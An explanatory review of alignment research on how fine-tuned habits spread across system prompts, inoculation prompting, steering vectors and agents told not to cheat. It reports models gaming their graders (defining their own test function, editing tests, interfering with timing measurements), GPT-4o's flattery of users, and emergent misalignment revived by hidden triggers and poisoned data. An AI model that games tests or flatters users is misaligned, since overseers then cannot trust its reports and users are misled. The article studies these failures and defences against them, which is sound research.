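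To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' sums with praise, and reward hacking, which means passing a task's tests without doing the task. They trained each model on each behaviour in 15 separate runs, each with a different system prompt, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and personas such as an amnesiac, an angel and a merchant.

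They measured how far each habit spread by its narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness is the rate of a trained behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for the behaviour. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and in 39.4% on average with others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. In another experiment, goblin training under three persona prompts gave average rates of 63.8% with those prompts and 0.4% with others, a narrowness of 63.4 points. The measure needs to be read together with the rates, because a score of zero can mean either that the habit spread equally to other prompts or that the model never learned it.

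The researchers measured distance from the default persona using the models' activations before any fine-tuning. With each system prompt in place, they ran the models on 10,000 passages of web text and averaged the activations at the last token of the input. They then compared the direction of this average with the direction of the average for no system prompt, across a band of middle layers. The distance is zero when the two directions are the same.

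Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower habits. The correlation, calculated for each behaviour and then averaged, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squared, those values correspond to roughly half and a third of the variation in narrowness. Zhao and colleagues say that the strength of the relationship varies between behaviours. They also say that distance predicts which prompts will confine a habit better than others, but not how far a particular habit will spread.

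Another of their experiments supports this. They trained Llama on risky financial advice with an arbitrary system prompt, then asked it general questions outside finance, with and without that prompt. When the prompt was a session number, 57.1% of answers were misaligned with it and 48.8% without it. When the prompt described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. A session number doesn't give the model a different persona, so it makes sense that training with one would change its usual persona.

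### Swapping activations back

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to look for where in the model a habit arises, which the correlation does not show. This method replaces some of the trained model's activations with the untrained model's activations on the same input. If the habit weakens, the replaced activations were contributing to it.

They patched one layer at a time, either at the beginning of the conversation, which contains the system prompt, or at the short run of tokens that marks the start of the assistant's reply. These marker tokens are the same in every conversation, whatever the system prompt.

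Patching the system prompt had the larger effect on habits that stayed narrow, while patching the start of the reply had the larger effect on habits that spread. In the Qwen model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the start of the reply at one middle layer cut the hacking rate from 72% to 46%. Patching the earliest or latest layers left the habit intact.

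This is a reasonable mechanism for the spread, since a habit that depends on tokens present in every conversation would appear in every conversation. But it doesn't cleanly separate a shared persona from local ones, because attention also carries information from the system prompt into the activations at the start of the reply. The patching covered only goblins and reward hacking, in a model with 4 billion parameters.

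### What the small models did not reproduce

The experiment closest to OpenAI's case, fine-tuning under the playful opening line of the Nerdy prompt, gave the opposite result on its own. The goblin habit stayed with the prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9, whereas OpenAI's training had spread it more widely.

The order of training can change this. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under a persona prompt. The figures are percentages of replies with goblins, averaged over three persona prompts:

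| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Persona prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Training under the persona prompt raised the goblin rate outside that prompt by 21.6 points in a model that already had the habit, but left it at 0.4% in a fresh model. Earlier goblin training also made sycophancy spread further, reducing its narrowness from 20.7 to 7.4.

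This matches OpenAI's situation better. Its models went through repeated rounds of training, and goblins turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If some of those examples came without the Nerdy prompt, they would have had the same effect as the first round here, and the effects of later rewards for playfulness would have spread more easily. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the examples.

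Zhao and colleagues also tested the role of distance more directly. They trained the model to answer web text under the playful prompt as it would by default, which cut that prompt's distance from the default persona from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and then taught the habits as before. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Making the two personas nearly identical by the distance measure was enough to spread reward hacking beyond the playful prompt, but the goblins stayed mostly confined to it.

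One reason may be that the goblin examples are so distinctive. A model can lower its training loss by learning to mention goblins under a certain system prompt, whatever persona goes with it. The Persona Hierarchy Model explains goblins less well than it explains the other habits, even though OpenAI's goblins helped to motivate it. It also does not address the pattern across ChatGPT's personalities, where the habit was strongest under prompts resembling the trained one. Its prediction depends on how far the training prompt is from the default, not on how similar other prompts are to the training prompt.

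Both models are also far smaller than GPT-5.5. The 120 runs used LoRA and supervised examples, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward. Larger models follow system prompts more precisely, so they might keep a habit better confined. But they also go through far more rounds of training, which made confinement worse in these experiments. The study can't show which effect is larger.

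Zhao and colleagues tested the goblin models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" with unseen system prompts, one of which was OpenAI's goblin ban for Codex, word for word. They published only the average over all the unseen prompts, 39.4% for Qwen and 50.5% for Llama. The separate figure for the ban would be the first controlled measurement of how well that instruction suppresses a goblin habit.

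### A penalty for changing the default

If habits spread by changing the default persona, training could hold that persona still. Zhao and colleagues add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + w × KL under no system prompt

This is the KL penalty described earlier, with w in place of β and the original model as the reference. Unlike the usual version, it leaves the model free to change under the prompt it is training on.

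With the penalty, the goblin habit learned under the helpful-assistant prompt spread much less to other prompts. Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Llama's rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. Mixing the original model's ordinary replies into the training data worked about as well and is simpler.

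The more useful test was reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader called a test function that the model could define for itself, so an empty function earned the same top reward as a correct solution. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt describing an expert programmer, then tested it with that prompt and three others, including one that forbade reward hacking. These are the ranges over the four prompts, in percent:

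| Training | Problems solved correctly | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3–43.3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.3–45.4 | 41.8–54.7 |
| With the usual KL penalty | 38.9–42.0 | 0 |
| With the penalty on the default persona | 42.7–45.1 | 0–0.2 |

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 53.6% of cases even when told not to. The usual penalty prevented cheating but also prevented most of the learning, while the new penalty kept most of the accuracy gain. With inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases in this test.

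The result is impressive, but it supports the persona theory less than it seems to. The theory predicts that the penalty will confine cheating to the programmer prompt, but cheating disappeared there too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, and reinforcement learning cannot reward what the model never tries. If so, the penalty prevented the habit from forming rather than confining it to one prompt. When a prompt described the loophole and invited the model to use it, some cheating remained, at 7.6% with the weakest penalty.

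The penalty would have fixed OpenAI's problem only if OpenAI had applied it early, because it keeps the default persona as it was at the start of training. A model that already mentioned goblins by default would continue to do so.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

A year before the goblins, OpenAI tried to suppress a more serious habit with a prompt, and replaced the model within days. It had finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

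By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to its training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Trial users liked the new model, and it did well on the standard tests. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

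At the time, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI put more emphasis on the system message. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes his post, which said that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had found an "antidote". Someone had extracted both versions of the prompt from the chatbot, and the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user during the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports the same comparison.

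Both accounts can be true. An instruction to adapt to the user would do more damage in a model whose training had just made it more sycophantic. If the prompt was part of the cause, Sunday's change corrected that part. Separating the prompt's effect from the training's would require sycophancy rates for the updated model with the old prompt, the updated model with the new prompt, and the restored model, but OpenAI didn't publish them.

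The rollback is also only weak evidence that the new prompt failed. OpenAI started it the next day, before it could have learned much about how well the prompt was working. Restoring a model it already trusted was also safer than relying on a prompt it had written in a hurry. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

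### When a new prompt is a repair

Changing the prompt fixes a fault that the prompt caused. If xAI's explanation of Grok's extremist posts is right, deleting the old instructions removed the main cause. Retiring Nerdy likewise fixed the part of the goblin problem that came from its prompt.

When the cause of a behaviour is in the weights, a prompt is only a stopgap, however well it works. Deleting the instruction and seeing whether the behaviour returns is a way to test for this. The goblins would presumably return if the Codex ban were deleted, since Arena saw them in GPT-5.5 without it. Every product built on such a model needs its own copy of the instruction, and replies from conversations that lack it can carry the habit into the next model's training data.

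A stopgap may still be all that a company needs. An occasional goblin in a coding assistant harms nobody, and retraining GPT-5.5 to remove it would have cost far more than adding a sentence to the prompt. A partial fix is riskier when the problem is flattery that encourages people to act on their worst impulses. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If the updated model had given seriously harmful encouragement to 1% of them each week, an instruction that prevented 90% of those cases would still have left half a million people affected.

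OpenAI also had an earlier version of GPT-4o with almost the same abilities, and could go back to it in a day. But going back from GPT-5.5 would have meant giving up a new model because of its metaphors.

A developer can also turn an instruction into a lasting fix by training the model on the replies it produces, as Maiya and colleagues did with characters and Wallace and colleagues with the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI could in principle have collected GPT-5.5's replies under the Codex ban, checked them for irrelevant mentions of creatures, and fine-tuned the model on the clean replies without the ban in the prompt. Instead, it removed the reward and filtered the data for later models, and its account doesn't include a goblin rate for a model trained with those changes.

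## Instructions and steering used during training

A developer can build an instruction's effect into a model by collecting replies written with the instruction in the prompt and training on them without it. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead takes training data that show an unwanted trait, adds an instruction asking for that trait, trains on the result, and removes the instruction before the model goes into use. The model then shows the trait much less than it would have after training on the same data without the instruction.

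Two teams published this method in October 2025, after discovering that they were testing the same idea.

### Learning capitals without learning Spanish

The simplest experiment comes from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took school maths questions with correct answers and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up both habits and shows them on unrelated questions too. Suppose that the developer wants only the capitals. The procedure is:

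1. Put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
2. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
3. Remove the sentence and ask the model ordinary questions.

After training with an instruction to answer in Spanish, GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals, even though no training example contained an English answer. When the training instruction was to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

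The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and tested it with two system prompts that don't mention either habit. These are the percentages of replies that showed exactly one of the two:

| Instruction during training | English capitals, "helpful assistant" prompt | Spanish without capitals, same prompt | English capitals, "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
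| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speak Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Use capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The first row is low because that model had learned both habits together. Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly, but inoculating against Spanish gave the desired result in only 35% of replies with the first test prompt. Adding two words to that prompt raised this to 75%, so the outcome depends on the test prompt as well as the training prompt. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less strongly, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

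A developer can also inoculate part of a dataset. After training on a dataset with half its answers in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

### Insecure code

The more serious use concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

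Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt. They then removed that sentence and asked the model eight open questions 100 times each. A judge model rated close to 0% of the answers as misaligned. The same sentence also reduced the misalignment caused by training on examples of reward hacking, and even on examples of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

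The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, but the malice named in the instruction did not spread. This suits a developer who needs the narrow behaviour, but it shows that inoculation does not neutralise everything bad in a dataset.

The wording has to describe the trait. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also prevented the misalignment, while a very similar instruction that didn't mention errors had no effect. "You are evil" was clearly less effective than "You are malicious".

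The instruction can work without identifying the bad examples. To imitate an attacker who poisons training data, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 secure ones and put a special marker in the user's message of each insecure example. The trained model gave misaligned answers when it saw the marker. Telling the model during training that it was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared mostly stopped the marker from triggering these answers, even though the instruction didn't name the marker.

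In the second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that all cheated by returning the exact value expected by the one visible test. The training instructions asked for this cheating, for example by requesting code that passes the visible test but fails on any other input. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, even though all the training solutions were cheats. It had apparently learned correct syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use does not by itself explain the result.

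### Less for the weights to learn

Both teams offer roughly the same explanation. If the instruction already makes the model produce the trait, the model predicts the training examples well, so training changes the weights little.

The arithmetic of supervised fine-tuning supports this. The loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, and its slope with respect to the token's score is −(1 − p), so training pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of the first Spanish word from 1% to 95%. The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capital letters, so those still get nearly the full push.

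Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let T₀ be the level of the trait in the untrained model, T_s its level in the untrained model when given the instruction, and T* the level that the training data reward. Training with the instruction in place takes the model from T_s to T*. If a fraction k of that change carries over once the instruction is gone, then

trait after inoculated training = T₀ + k(T* − T_s)

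For example, let T₀ = 10, T* = 90 and k = 0.9. An instruction that raises the trait only to 30 leaves the trained model at 10 + 0.9 × (90 − 30) = 64, while one that raises it to 85 leaves the model at 14.5. A developer can therefore compare candidate instructions on the model before training, which takes little compute, and then train with the one that raises the trait most.

This rule of thumb worked moderately well. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented sycophancy much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", which means almost the same thing. And in the Qwen coding experiment, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, so by this rule they should not have helped, yet they inoculated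 anyway. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had not been trained to follow instructions. It was learning to do so from the same examples, so the instructions may have started to take effect partway through training.

The best evidence that an instruction works through what the model already associates with it comes from an experiment by Tan and colleagues. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the system prompt, and it still answered in Spanish when told "You are Bob". When they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to associate Alice with German, the same prompt did not stop German from spreading to its answers as Bob. A similar experiment with capital letters instead of German showed a weaker effect.

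One result fits the explanation badly. Models can pick up a preference from seemingly unrelated data written by another model that has it. After training on number lists from a model told to love owls, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Telling it during training that it loved owls prevented this, but so did telling it that it hated owls, which should have made owl-loving data more surprising. Telling it that it loved birds had no effect. Tan and colleagues suspect that the data had made the word "owl" more prominent, in which case what the model learned was not a preference.

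### Brevity, empathy and honesty

Inoculation can also stop a model from learning a trait that the developer wanted. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. The model learned almost all of the playfulness that it would have learned from ordinary training, but almost none of the brevity. They then trained it on replies that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. This time the instruction stopped the model from learning playfulness, as intended, but also from learning empathy.

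The formula accounts for both outcomes. Asking for brevity does not make a reply more playful, so training still had to teach playfulness. Asking for playfulness also makes replies warmer, which left less empathy for training to teach. A test of the assumption behind the formula measured eight traits under four combinations of data and instruction. It found that k was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for the largest changes.

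In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then tested whether this training would make it confess to something more serious. A system prompt gave the model an objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 revealed none of the details, while the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

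Li and colleagues then repeated the training with three different system prompts and removed them for the test:

| System prompt during training | What the "less to learn" account predicts | Confession of secret objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Admit factual errors | Less | Fell to zero in two of four tasks |
| Be uncompromisingly honest in general | Less | Rose in two of four tasks |
| Do not admit errors | Much more | Rose in one of four tasks |

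Only the first result clearly matches. The second is the opposite of the insecure code result, where a broad instruction to be malicious kept malice from generalizing.

An instruction used during training might both make the replies less surprising and indicate what kind of behaviour they exemplify. If the prompt is about honesty in general, the model may treat admitting a wrong date as an instance of honesty and extend that honesty to secrets. But by the same reasoning, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" should have spread malice, so this explanation is inconclusive. Li and colleagues conclude that developers will probably have to tune such prompts case by case.

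The honesty result may also be partly due to weaker obedience to the system prompt. Confessing meant disobeying that prompt, and in a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the training had lowered obedience to the system prompt from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but is unlikely to be the main cause, and they recommend repeating the test with secrets that no system prompt protects.

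### Prompts that bring the trait back

The main limit of inoculation is that the trait often remains in the model and returns with certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" easily brought out misalignment in their inoculated insecure-code model, and that even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 eight times on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested the resulting models with harmless system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce misaligned answers. Misaligned answers were especially common with a prompt that encouraged political incorrectness in words very close to the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's extremist posts. The same prompts produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained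 on secure code. The effect of a sentence in a system prompt can therefore depend almost entirely on what the model learned to associate with it during earlier training.

Even an instruction against the trait can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that hides a Hitler persona behind an unusual formatting request. After ordinary training on it, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to that request. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompt nearly eliminated the persona in nine of ten runs. But when the researchers included the same sentence in the test prompt, the rate rose to almost 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also revived the persona, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

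These effects vary a great deal by chance. With the "be funny" prompt, some trained models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of replies, although they differed only in their random seed. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original revived it.

So "less to learn" can only be part of the explanation. The model still doesn't predict the training examples perfectly, and it can reduce the remaining error by linking the trait to the words of the instruction instead of changing its behaviour everywhere. This fits the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which training under a prompt far from the default persona mostly changes the persona that prompt evokes. The link to the instruction's words also explains why an opposite instruction can trigger the trait, since it shares most of its words with the original.

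The usual safety test is therefore misleading for a company deploying a model. The model can give no misaligned answers without a system prompt and still give them under the company's own prompt, if that prompt resembles something in the training data.

Inoculation may also make a model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues checked six models and found that two were more likely to follow instructions asking for the unwanted behaviour than models trained without inoculation.

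### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Both papers from October 2025 used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prewritten replies, but reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the replies itself. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in a production reinforcement learning setting, and Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. In that setting, the training prompt permits reward hacking, so a model that does it is no longer breaking a rule.

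The "less to learn" argument has a counterpart here. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training pushes each attempt up or down according to

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

If permission to cheat makes the model cheat successfully on every attempt at a problem, all the attempts earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model cheats successfully on only one attempt in eight, training strongly reinforces that attempt.

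Dubiński and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning might also leave fewer hidden triggers, because the model trains on replies it would already have given under the instruction. They imitated this with supervised training, teaching GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions from either its own replies or those of another model, Qwen3-32B. When the training instruction was present again, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time after training on its own replies and about 22% of the time after training on Qwen3-32B's. Prompts similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any effect after GPT-4.1 trained on its own replies.

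Training a model on its own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data, as Anthropic's setup does, reduced the triggered misalignment but did not eliminate it. These experiments only imitate reinforcement learning, so they cannot show how many triggers remain in Anthropic's models.

Inoculation has had less success elsewhere. It did not stop a small model from cheating in Zhao and colleagues' programming test, described earlier. Wichers and colleagues had also seen early signs that the method weakens with longer training, possibly because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction. This could matter more in reinforcement learning, which often runs for a long time.

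### Adding the unwanted vector

A steering vector can replace the instruction. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced preventative steering, in which the developer steers the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stops afterwards.

In the flattery example from the first section, the vector was v = (3, 1) and the model's activation in the middle of a reply was (2, 2). Suppose the flattering replies in the training data require an activation of (5, 3). Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce (5, 3). If the developer adds v during training, the activation is already (5, 3), so the weights don't need to change. When the model is later used without the vector, the activation is (2, 2) again.

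The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector when the model is used. That also turns (5, 3) into (2, 2), but it shifts every other token's activation too. If training left another token's activation at (1, 0), the subtraction moves it to (−2, −1), although nothing was wrong with it. Preventative steering avoids that particular damage because it doesn't alter activations after training.

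The developer still has to choose the right strength for the vector. If the developer adds 2v during training, the activation becomes (8, 4), and training changes the weights so that the activation falls by (3, 1) to the required (5, 3). Without the vector, the activation is then (−1, 1), and the model flatters less than it did originally. Wichers and colleagues observed the same overshoot in one of their experiments with prompts, where the instruction had elicited more of the trait than the data contained.

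Unlike preventative steering, inoculation prompting doesn't require access to activations, so customers of a fine-tuning service can use it. Preventative steering may have the advantage that its vector contains no words that could become a trigger.

### Steering as a training signal

Vectors can also help a model to learn what the developer does want. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, had each model answer the training questions before any training. They then recorded how its activations on its own answer differed from those on the reference answer. While training on the reference answers, they turned the activations slightly in the direction of this difference, or added the average difference over all questions. They used no vector in the test. Here are the percentages of school maths problems that each model solved:

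| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Average vector | Separate vector for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.1 | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 63.1 | 61.8 |

Across four kinds of task, at least one version of the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons on the Qwen models. Replacing the vectors with random noise lowered the smallest model's score to 54.8%, so the vectors' direction matters. On Llama, the separate vectors gained only 0.2 points on average, apparently because the researchers had decided in advance to use a middle layer in every model, and that layer did not suit Llama. Using the vectors at some other layers gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning.

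This result seems to conflict with preventative steering, which also pushes the activations towards the training examples but makes the model learn less from them, whereas here it learns more. One possible explanation is that reference answers differ from the model's own in style as well as correctness. If the vector supplies the unfamiliar style, training can change the weights mainly to improve the mathematics. The vector would then be a kind of inoculation against style. This would also fit the finding that the gains grew with the mismatch between the model's own answers and the reference answers, reaching 12% when the references came from a model that reasons at length. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they do report that adding the vector again after training removes the gain.

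They also apply steering to reinforcement learning. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. They adjust the advantages of these failed attempts using a direction that separates correct attempts from wrong ones, so that the model can still learn from them. The improvement carried over to new maths problems. The method failed for writing code, where the direction towards the reference solution conflicted with the direction towards passing the tests.

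### What later training removes

Chen and colleagues ran their test without the steering vector, so the gains they measured came from changes to the weights. Later training could change the weights again and undo those gains.

The experiment with Alice and Bob shows that further training can easily overwrite a habit, depending on the prompt used in that training. The model had learned to speak Spanish as Bob. A second round of training on German answers, with the ordinary prompt "You are a helpful assistant", made Bob speak German too. When the prompt was "You are Alice" or "You always speak German", Bob still spoke Spanish after training on the same German answers.

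Later training can hide a behaviour without completely removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful replies. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the prompt but only around ten answers in 2,400, so the later training had removed most of the behaviour.

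Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid far more misalignment. With 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary replies, GPT-4o seemed well behaved on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. These results concern habits learned from examples. A habit trained with the help of a steering vector is also a change to the weights, so it could presumably fade in the same way, but how quickly would have to be tested separately.

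### Building the control channel in from the start

All these methods adapt a model that has already learned to take instructions and ordinary text through the same channel. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model from scratch with a separate channel for control signals. The largest version, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters.

They divided the pretraining documents into short segments and used a sparse autoencoder to label what each segment contained. They used the autoencoder only for labelling; steering with directions from such autoencoders worked poorly in AxBench. They merged similar labels and discarded poor ones, which left 844. During training, the model receives some of the labels for the segment it is about to predict, each marked as present or absent. A separate network processes these labels, and the part of the model that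 writes text can read the result but cannot change it. Because the labels describe the coming text, the model learns to rely on them, and an operator can later steer it by setting them.

Castillo and colleagues explain the benefit with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to guess from the context which source it is imitating:

P(next word) = P(word | Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | context) + P(word | Reddit) × P(Reddit | context)

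Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.1% in Wikipedia text and 10% in Reddit text. If the context makes Reddit 10% likely to be the source, the insult has a probability of about 1.1%. A user who writes a few Reddit-like sentences may raise the likelihood of Reddit to 90%, and the probability of the insult to about 9%. If the operator has set the source to Wikipedia through the separate channel, the insult's probability stays near 0.1%. This protection is partial, because the words already in the context still affect the prediction within each source.

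In the paper's tests, an adversary tried to undo the steering with optimised prompts and with freely trained vectors in place of words. Mancelle-3B resisted these attacks much better than two similar-sized open models steered by prompts or activations. Its steering was also stronger than Pythia-2.8B's, but the paper calls it only "competitive" with that of Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on over 20 times as much text. The fairest comparison is between a 400-million-parameter version and a conventional model with the same size and training recipe, where the model with the separate channel did better on both steering and robustness.

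An operator can use the channel to steer only towards what the 844 labels can describe. A method for translating a one-sentence request into labels raised the similarity to the ideal setting from 0.03 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, so the context can influence its behaviour again. The attacks did not change the weights, so the results do not show whether the channel would still work after further fine-tuning. Adding the channel to an existing model requires repeating the pretraining, which makes it by far the most expensive of these methods to adopt.

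## Agents told not to cheat

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and checks the results over many steps, often with little supervision. Companies train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, often using automated tests to score their work. Anything that makes the tests pass then earns the reward, including code that doesn't solve the problem. Inoculation prompting and the penalty for changing the default persona both act against this kind of cheating during training. People who use a finished agent usually can't retrain it, so they have to tell it not to cheat.

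### Four requests that made little difference

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that it had tried asking models not to cheat. The report described leading models cheating on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites one example, in which a model interfered with how the scoring program measured time.

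METR compared the original prompt with four other wordings. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Wording | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Keep to the methods that whoever set the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
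| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The last wording mentions optimisation techniques, so the task was probably to make a program run faster.

All the rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per wording. If so, the model reward hacked in 16 runs with no request, 14 with "Please do not reward hack" and 19 with the request to use intended methods. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that any wording reduced reward hacking or that the request to use intended methods increased it. The table does rule out a large reduction, because 14 cases in 20 runs would be extremely unlikely if a request had cut the true rate to 20%.

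These instructions were weak, though. Most were a single polite sentence, and none told the model what to do if it couldn't succeed without cheating. "Please do not cheat" also doesn't specify what counts as cheating.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It's often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests really solves the task. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the tests to contradict the task's written description. An agent that follows the description must fail the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

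Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input had to return 3 instead. The "conflicting" version kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, so the function had to return both 2 and 3 for the same input.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks: 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 349 repairs to real, multi-file software projects from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the software repairs, the team ran the altered tests on the original, correct repair and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task where either passed.

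The agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times and received a report on the failed tests after each attempt. Their instructions were to give the description priority over the tests and not to modify the tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. These are the rates on the conflicting software repairs, including a variant in which the agent could end the task by reporting a fault to a human:

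| Model | Looser prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt and a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller reduction |
| o3 | Not reported | 49% | 12% |

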